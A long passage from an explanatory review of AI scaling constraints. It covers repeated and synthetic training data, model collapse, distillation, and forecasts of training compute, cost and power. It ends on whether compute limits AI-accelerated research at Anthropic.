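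Their measurements support the cautious multiplier in Epoch's stock estimate. If a developer makes 5.5 passes over a dataset and the repeats are worth half as much as fresh text, the dataset is worth 1 + 4.5/2, or 3.25, times its size in fresh text. That is close to the middle of Epoch's range of two to five.

How developers repeat text also matters. Repeating one portion several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats across training, even with the same number of tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times did significant damage. This is one reason to remove duplicates before training, even if the developer plans to repeat the whole dataset.

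### Learning more from the same text

These limits apply to ordinary training methods, and researchers have since looked for methods that allow more repetition. The fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues estimated assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Running five models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so they also tried to get the gain from a single model. They trained a new small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated jointly by eight models of the same size. It kept 83 percent of the improvement.

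Other methods vary the model's input on each pass through the data. Diffusion language models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, with a new selection hidden each time. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that they overtake ordinary next-word models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times, and it overtook an ordinary model trained under matched conditions.

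Researchers disagree about the cause. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the ordinary models' inputs and parameters helped but could not close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traced most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reported that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random disturbances and weight decay. If that is right, developers can get the benefit without switching to another kind of model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repetition also becomes more useful if developers update the model after smaller batches of text or cut the documents into new sequences on every pass.

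These experiments, too, used datasets thousands of times smaller than those used to train the largest models, so the size of the gain at full scale is still unknown.

### Access to public and private text

Epoch's estimate includes text that its owners don't allow developers to use. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, although compliance is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative found that in the year to 2024, new robots.txt rules restricted about 5 percent of all tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, but more than 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* reports that heavy crawling has knocked some sites offline and that AI answers reduce visits to sites, which gives publishers more reason to block crawlers.

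Some owners sell access instead. Reddit and News Corp signed licensing deals with AI developers in 2024, each reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Court rulings have also affected the price. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge also ruled for the developer but warned that such training would be unlawful in many circumstances. Under rulings like these, developers can still use books, but they have to pay for copies and face legal risk.

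A common reply to these forecasts is that the public web is a tiny part of the world's data. OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes ways of using private data without exposing it, estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01 percent of all data and that more than 180 zettabytes (180 trillion gigabytes) remain. But the estimate includes every kind of data, most of which may be of little or no use for training a language model.

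Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of text, and that adding both to the indexed web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also violate people's privacy, and several competing companies control them. Villalobos and colleagues also judged the web's images and video, equivalent to about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, too little to prevent a bottleneck.

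Private data are more promising for filling gaps in coverage. Hospital records and laboratory results describe work that barely appears on the public web, so a modest amount could teach a model things that many more web pages would not.

### Where the shortage went

For English, the predicted shortage has shifted from the quantity of text to its quality. A lack of text did not stop progress in 2024, and the disclosed training sets of 2026 are still much smaller than the estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers have instead worked on getting better text, through stricter filters, repetition and rewriting by models. Forethought adds that they now pay experts for worked examples and build environments in which models can practise.

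The stock of human-written text is still finite, so it would be too strong to say that this bottleneck has dissolved. If training datasets grow 2.4 times a year from 33 trillion tokens in 2026, they would reach 300 trillion before 2029. At the slower growth rate of the disclosed models, they would reach it around 2032. Undisclosed models may already be closer to that limit.

The shortage has persisted for most other languages. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering a large multilingual web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, and training on those tokens 40 times would be equivalent to having about 1.5 billion fresh tokens at best. Korean has more text, but *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a special model built to recover Korean text from PDF files.

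## Synthetic text: rewriting, generation and model collapse

Developers who run short of human writing can use extra computing power to have models write new text or rewrite existing text, producing trillions of synthetic tokens. An obvious objection is that a model may not learn anything from text that another model produced.

A model that writes training text draws its facts from its own parameters and the documents in its prompt. It can't supply a fact that is missing from both, but it can make the available facts easier to learn. Suppose a web page mentions that a bridge opened in 1890 after eight years of construction. A model can turn this into a question about when construction began, with the worked answer 1890 − 8 = 1882. The page implies this date without stating it. Training on the new version teaches a model the reasoning as well as the fact, and a program can check the subtraction.

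Developers make synthetic text by rewriting existing documents, by generating new textbooks and exercises, or by having a large model write material for a smaller one.

### Rewriting existing documents

In rewriting, also called rephrasing, the facts come from a document that a person wrote. A developer gives a model the document and an instruction, such as "rewrite this in the style of Wikipedia" or "turn this into questions and answers". The model writes a new version, a filter removes bad output, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary text for pretraining.

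In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues ran an early test of training on rewritten web text. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on web text plus 85 billion tokens of question-and-answer rewrites. The model predicted the text in a varied test collection better than models trained on twice as much real text.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, directly compares rewriting with repetition. One pass over a text full of facts isn't enough for a model to absorb them, so the team trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

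| Training text | Passes | Correct answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 each | 28.9% |

Repeating a single rewrite ten times produces 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, so the gain can't come only from varied wording. Clearer wording may also help.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. The Kimi team split long documents into pieces, rewrote them in order using the surrounding text as context, and rejoined them. An automatic check then compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. Even so, the team rewrote each collection at most twice and listed factual accuracy among the unsolved problems.

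The benefit of rewriting depends heavily on the format. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained on the best ordinary web dataset, from DataComp-LM, scored 13.8. When half the tokens came from documents rewritten as mathematical word problems, models scored 15.3. Rewriting as tables gave 14.8, and plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia gave only 13.1.

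Part of that gain probably comes from practice with the test format, since many of the tests consist of questions about facts or a passage. On two tests of everyday common sense, models trained on the rewritten formats did worse than models trained on web text. But rewriting also made some use of pages that a strict filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web dataset with rewrites of low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0.

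The rewriting model can be small. Rewrites by a model with 1 billion parameters were about as useful as those by a model with 27 billion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found a higher threshold. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further improvement. A small model may be enough because the document supplies the facts and the rewriter only has to understand it.

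In an experiment by Niklaus and colleagues, variety in synthetic text mattered more than whether the outputs were complete and correctly formatted. They asked two small models to write mathematical problems with solutions. Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2 completed only 68 percent of its solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. Qwen 3's text was repetitive, and in a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem".

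### Generating textbooks and exercises

A developer can also ask a model to write a lesson from scratch. The facts then come from the model's parameters, so any mistakes it has learned can end up in the lesson. Variety is also harder to get, because a model asked a thousand times for a Python lesson will write many similar ones. To get more variety, Kang and colleagues used random keywords from web pages as topics and asked for textbooks aimed at different readers.

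The best-known early case is phi-1, a small coding model from Microsoft. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues trained it for about eight passes over 7 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written some of this text, and the rest was web material filtered for "textbook quality". The model then trained on fewer than 200 million tokens of exercises. With 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, on the first attempt. This was among the best results of the time, and competitors used much larger models and datasets. Because the team combined generated lessons, strict filtering and exercises similar in kind to the test, the score alone doesn't show how much the generated lessons contributed.

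Later methods often generate text from existing material. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns web documents into mathematics training data. Adding more of this data improved performance up to a limit, which an 8-billion-parameter model reached at about 1 trillion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers started with real programs and added model-written summaries, tests, code reviews and translations into other programming languages. In mathematics and code, developers can also keep only the problems and solutions that an automatic checker accepts.

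### Training on a larger model's outputs

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word:

loss = −Σ q(w) × ln p(w)

Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A human-written sentence supplies one correct word after "Ice melts in", such as "warm". A teacher might give "warm" a probability of 0.4, "hot" 0.3 and "the" 0.2, and spread the rest over other words. The student learns from one example that several continuations make sense.

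Developers often use a simpler method that requires only the teacher's text. They collect questions, have the teacher write answers with its reasoning, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the remaining text. Hugging Face trained its small SmolLM3 model this way, with post-training data that came almost entirely from larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Kim and colleagues also used distillation when they trained a single model on text from eight others.

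The student's new knowledge comes from the teacher, and so indirectly from the human text and feedback used to train the teacher. Distillation lets other developers avoid collecting this data again, but someone has to train the teacher first. Distillation also passes on common knowledge better than rare knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that small students tend to make things up and often fail on obscure facts. A developer with the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, so it needs a way to select the best of that model's own answers.

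### How much synthetic text developers use

Some developers now disclose using trillions of synthetic tokens. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion for Arcee's models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of code. Arcee's largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mixture of 20 trillion. If the mixture included all the synthetic tokens, they made up about 40 percent of it. The K2-Horizon team disclosed a larger amount, 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

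The rewriting method for Trinity built on *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI's own study. An 8-billion-parameter model in that study reached the accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, an open web dataset, up to 7.7 times faster. The speedup was 2.7 times against an earlier synthetic dataset from NVIDIA, which is the more informative comparison for a developer who already uses synthetic text.

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find the best share of synthetic text in the training data. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone when the data budget was large. The best share of rewritten text was around 30 percent. The best share of generated textbooks was lower, and was below 5 percent in small training runs. Niklaus and colleagues instead found that scores peaked with 60 to 80 percent rewritten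 text.

Differences in the experiments could explain much of this disagreement. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary English text, which favours training on such text. Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up mostly of questions, which favours training on text rewritten as questions and worked answers. The 30 percent figure is rough because the detailed search covered 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between. The web text in that study was unfiltered, so good filtering alone might have produced some of the 5- to 10-fold speedup.

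### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that errors accumulate when models are trained on other models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the data, meaning rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

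"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" identifies three sources of error. A finite sample misses some rare items, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure adds errors. The first is enough to cause collapse even without the other two.

A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows why. Start with a curve whose variance is 1, so that V₀ = 1. Draw n samples, estimate the mean and variance from them, and discard the original curve. Then draw n new samples from the estimated curve and repeat. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) give the exact rule for the variance V after each generation k:

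V₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Vₖ × X/(n − 1)

X is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and its average is n − 1. Each generation therefore multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. It may seem that the variance should stay about the same, but ups and downs of equal size don't cancel when they multiply. A 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9, or 99 percent, of the original. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so in a typical run:

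Vₖ ≈ e^(−k/(n−1))

| Generations | Typical variance with 100 samples | Typical variance with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |

The variance averaged over all possible runs stays at 1, because a few runs with a huge variance balance the many in which it almost disappears. But with probability 1, the variance in any given run eventually shrinks towards zero. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow with large datasets.

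Rare words disappear much sooner. If a model learns only how often each word occurs and then writes a new corpus of the same length, a word that occurred once has a 63 percent chance of appearing in the new corpus. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, its chance of surviving ten generations is about 16 percent. A word that started with ten occurrences has an 82 percent chance, and one with a hundred is almost certain to survive. A larger corpus does not improve the odds for a word that still occurs only once.

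Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with OPT-125m, a real language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. After training on the real articles, the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 34, equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Over nine generations without any original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about church architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

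Shumailov and colleagues worried that as AI text spreads across the web, developers may be unable to tell it from human writing, and that anyone who collected web pages earlier would have a lasting advantage. Losing the tails of the distribution would also do the most harm where rare cases matter, such as for small social groups.

Other researchers take the objection further. According to Kang and colleagues, a small GPT-2 model was damaged in one experiment when only 1 percent of its training data was synthetic. *Position* (2025), which disputes many claims about model collapse, quotes a finding from the same line of research that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data".

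### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

The bell-curve example and the worst of the OPT experiments both discard the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep it and add each new batch of synthetic data to all the earlier data.

They worked out the answer for linear regression, in which a model fits a weighted sum of d inputs to noisy data. Each generation adds T examples with noise of variance σ². The expected error after n generations is:

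- with replacement: c × n
- with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

In both cases, c = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, which is trained only on real data. After 10 generations, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. After 100 generations, it is 100c with replacement and 1.63c with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.645c, for any number of generations.

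Dilution explains the difference. By generation i, the newest batch is 1/i of the dataset, so its noise shifts the fitted weights 1/i as much as it would if the batch were the whole dataset. The error is squared, so the batch adds only 1/i² as much error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The loss rose from generation to generation when synthetic stories replaced the original ones, and stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the originals. When the team replaced the originals with an ever larger set of synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation did not come from the amount of data alone. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment did not test how well human language survives repeated training on model output.

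Accumulation limits the error but can still increase it. In the regression example, the error eventually becomes 64 percent higher than with the original data alone, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this as a general drawback of the method. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated synthetic pictures of faces, the error rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. However, the regression example assumes that synthetic data contain only the previous model's guesses, while rewrites of human documents and checked solutions contain more than that.

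Accumulation is much closer to what developers do. They keep old copies of the web and add new ones. Meta's training sets, for example, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Rewriting is safer still because developers can make each new version from the human original, so errors in one rewrite need not carry over to the next. Filtering also removes some of the bad output that the experiments left in.

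A filter can discard unusual human writing while letting polished AI text through. The reassuring evidence from larger models also covers only a short period. Kang and colleagues saw no decline from rewritten text, but they trained only one generation of models on it, none larger than 3 billion parameters. Training on their generated textbooks did cause some of the damage that collapse research predicts.

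### Synthetic text alone and in mixtures

Keeping human text in the training data helps guard against collapse over many generations, and most experiments find that mixing it with synthetic text also works better than synthetic text alone in a single round of training. Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text alone was no better than unfiltered web text, that generated textbooks alone were clearly worse, and that adding web text to either one improved results.

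An earlier comparison in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) points the same way. A successor to phi-1 trained without web data solved 34.1 percent of the HumanEval problems, and a version that also had filtered web text solved 41.4 percent. On common-sense questions, the two were nearly equal. Niklaus and colleagues made the comparison for each of their rewriting formats:

| Format of the rewritten text | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
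|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The difference for mathematical problems is too small to mean much, but the other three are well above the variation between repeated runs. The web text improved the results of these mixtures even though it was the weaker component, scoring only 11.82 by itself. Most of the improvement was on tests of everyday language and common sense, which fits the idea that rewriting removes some of the variety of human prose.

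*It's All Training* (2026) offers the best evidence for training on fully synthetic data. It describes SYNTH, a fully synthetic dataset built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on SYNTH were the most factually accurate of their size, despite using 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than their competitors. One of them declined to answer questions on about 67 percent of the subjects outside its source articles, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on web text. But in general tests by Niklaus and colleagues, an earlier release of SYNTH scored 10.0, well below the best web dataset's 13.8. A fully synthetic dataset can therefore work well for a small model with a limited purpose, but it is not yet a general replacement for the web, and SYNTH still depends on human-written articles for its facts.

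Of the three possible outcomes, "moved" fits best. Developers can now get much more training out of each human document, including poor ones, so the number of pages on the web limits them less. They lack source material on subjects and in languages that existing text covers badly, and reliable ways to check what models write. For example, a model that writes Basque badly will mostly generate bad Basque text for training.

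## Computing power: forecasts, efficiency gains and continuing shortage

Most substitutes for scarce data require extra computing power. Five passes over a dataset take five times the compute of one pass, and using a model to rewrite web pages takes compute for every page. If compute became scarce, developers would also find it harder to make up for missing data.

### Forecasts of unaffordable growth

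According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have produced only a 7-fold rise, so most of the growth came from using more chips for longer.

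Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argued that this rate could not last long, partly because of cost. As an illustration, if a leading training run cost $5 million in 2020, 11.5-fold annual growth in compute at constant prices would raise the cost to about $12 trillion in 2026, more than half of US GDP in 2020. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, costs would reach that level only about a year later. In CSET's own projection, the trend also became unsustainable before 2030, even with cheaper chips. CSET expected researchers to turn towards better algorithms and more specialised methods, but doubted that efficiency gains would fully offset slower growth in compute.

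Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that growth in training compute would slow, and the slowdown had already begun. By their figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model, which was only twice the 2017 record. If OpenAI's trend had continued, it would have used several hundred times that record.

The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown by an average of 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020. Six years of fourfold growth from there leads to about 10²⁷ in 2026, while 11.5-fold growth would have led to about 7 × 10²⁹. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, gives a figure of around 10²⁷ operations for that model, but this is a guess based on the company's overall supply of compute.

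Fourfold annual growth is much easier to afford. With compute per dollar doubling every two years, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would become a $2.6 billion run in 2026. Developers' revenue has also risen. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

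### Physical limits up to 2030

Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether fourfold growth could continue until 2030, assuming developers were willing to pay for it. Continuing at that rate would mean a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. For each possible limit, Epoch AI estimated the likely supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. The chip estimate is in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.

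| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

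Latency is the delay within each training step. A step can't start until the previous one has finished, and larger models take longer to pass data through all their layers. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens add little to what the model learns, so using more chips can't shorten the run.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its estimate of power demand starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Chips would be four times as energy-efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. Power demand would therefore grow by a factor of 5,000/24, or about 200, to 6 gigawatts.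 The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had a combined 5 gigawatts in 2024.

So far, developers seem to be roughly on schedule. If Mythos did take about 10²⁷ operations, fourfold growth a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ around the start of 2030. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, or nearly six years of Anthropic's compute spending at its late-2026 rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a leading system of similar scale in 2030, with two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts.

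### Ways to use less compute

Better algorithms are the most important substitute for compute. Anthropic has used the term "compute multipliers" for improvements that give the same performance with less compute (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A multiplier of 2 halves the compute a model needs. A training run's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by all the multipliers.

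The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year (CNAS (2024)). If compute per dollar doubles every two years, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.4 a year and better algorithms contribute the remaining 2.8. Combined with fourfold annual growth in raw compute, the algorithmic gains make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, close to the rate at which raw compute grew before 2018. Algorithms were improving in that earlier period too, so growth in effective compute has still slowed, but by less than growth in raw compute.

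A second method is to use less precise numbers. Training programs have commonly stored each number in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 values. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, compared with about 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. But 8 bits allow only 256 values, so developers have to rescale the numbers to avoid harmful rounding errors. They can't halve the number of bits many more times, because 4 bits allow only 16 values.

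Mixture-of-experts models save compute by running only part of the network for each token. A small router network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called "experts". Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so each token takes about 3 percent of the operations that an ordinary model of the same size would need. The real saving is smaller, because an ordinary model that large would probably perform better. Google's Switch Transformer, an early example from 2021, trained up to seven times as fast as comparable ordinary models on the same hardware. But all the experts, even the idle ones, have to be in memory, so the design reduces the need for computation but increases the need for memory, which is also scarce.

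Developers can also use more compute when the model answers questions, instead of during training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and longer reasoning often improves the answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training, so 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning from a model with 70 billion parameters take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. About 70 billion such answers would take as much compute as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Longer reasoning therefore takes little compute for a few hard problems, but a popular service answering a billion questions a day would match the training run in about 70 days.

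Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from longer thinking.

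### Falling prices and growing demand

These savings reach users as lower prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

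How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long models have been able to do it. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Just after a model first reached a given score, the price of reaching it fell at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate was 4.7-fold a year, possibly because the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Benchmark prices leave out the cost of checking the work.

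Lower prices have not reduced the total demand for compute. If the price of a task falls 13-fold, total spending rises when people do the task more than 13 times as often. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had made coal worth using in more places and Britain burned more of it.

When tokens cost less, it becomes worthwhile to let a model work on a programming task for hours, which takes far more tokens than answering a question. Many users also prefer a better model to paying less for the old one, and developers spend part of the revenue on training the next model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that the hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, yet demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026.

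### How developers divide their compute

Making training data also takes compute, and the amount depends heavily on the size of the model that writes it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To rewrite 10 trillion tokens, a model has to read them and write about as many new ones.

| Size of the rewriting model | Operations | Share of the training run |
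|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| 70 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| 400 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 250% |

Kang and colleagues found that rewriters with more than 8 billion parameters brought no further benefit, so a developer can save a lot of money by not using larger ones. Generating difficult problems and solutions is expensive because it takes a stronger model and many attempts are discarded. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is also expensive because the model has to attempt each problem many times.

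Final training runs seem to use only a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly on research. It estimated that only a minority of the research compute went into final training runs for released models, with the rest going into experiments, other training and unreleased models.

Anthropic proposed regular reporting of such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that research led by AI systems used about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July, and safety work about 6 percent. These figures begin to fill the data gap that Cunningham and colleagues pointed out. Neither the OpenAI estimate nor these two shares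 measure how much compute went into generating data.

### Whether compute limits AI-driven research

If AI systems do more of the research, people become less of a constraint and compute for experiments could become more of one. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

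METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. It found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

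Outsiders can't check that last finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers must have become. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress requires finding them two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must become 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Later improvements are also harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates the current speed-up at 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. On these figures, compute already limits research, since a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles or triples the rate of discovery.

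Whether it becomes a hard limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. With compute fixed and both inputs equally important at the start, a standard economic formula gives:

speed of discovery = (½ × L^r + ½)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

L is the speed-up in labour. When the elasticity is 1, the formula turns into the square root of L, which is Cotra's assumption.

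| Speed-up in labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5.0 | Unlimited |

The first column corresponds to Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, in which faster researchers achieve nothing without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's results rule out such strong views, because labour accelerated, compute growth did not, and progress still doubled. But Davidson adds that compute could become a bottleneck later. Today's data can't settle this because, at a tenfold speed-up, the table gives 2.4 for an elasticity of 0.7 and 3.2 for an elasticity of 1, a smaller difference than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. At a hundredfold speed-up, an elasticity of 0.7 gives less than 4 and an elasticity of 1 gives 10.

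Davidson's other concern is that some algorithmic improvements may help very large models but not small ones, so researchers whose compute had stopped growing might never discover or benefit from them. METR did not find any coming bottleneck, which Davidson counts as evidence against this concern.

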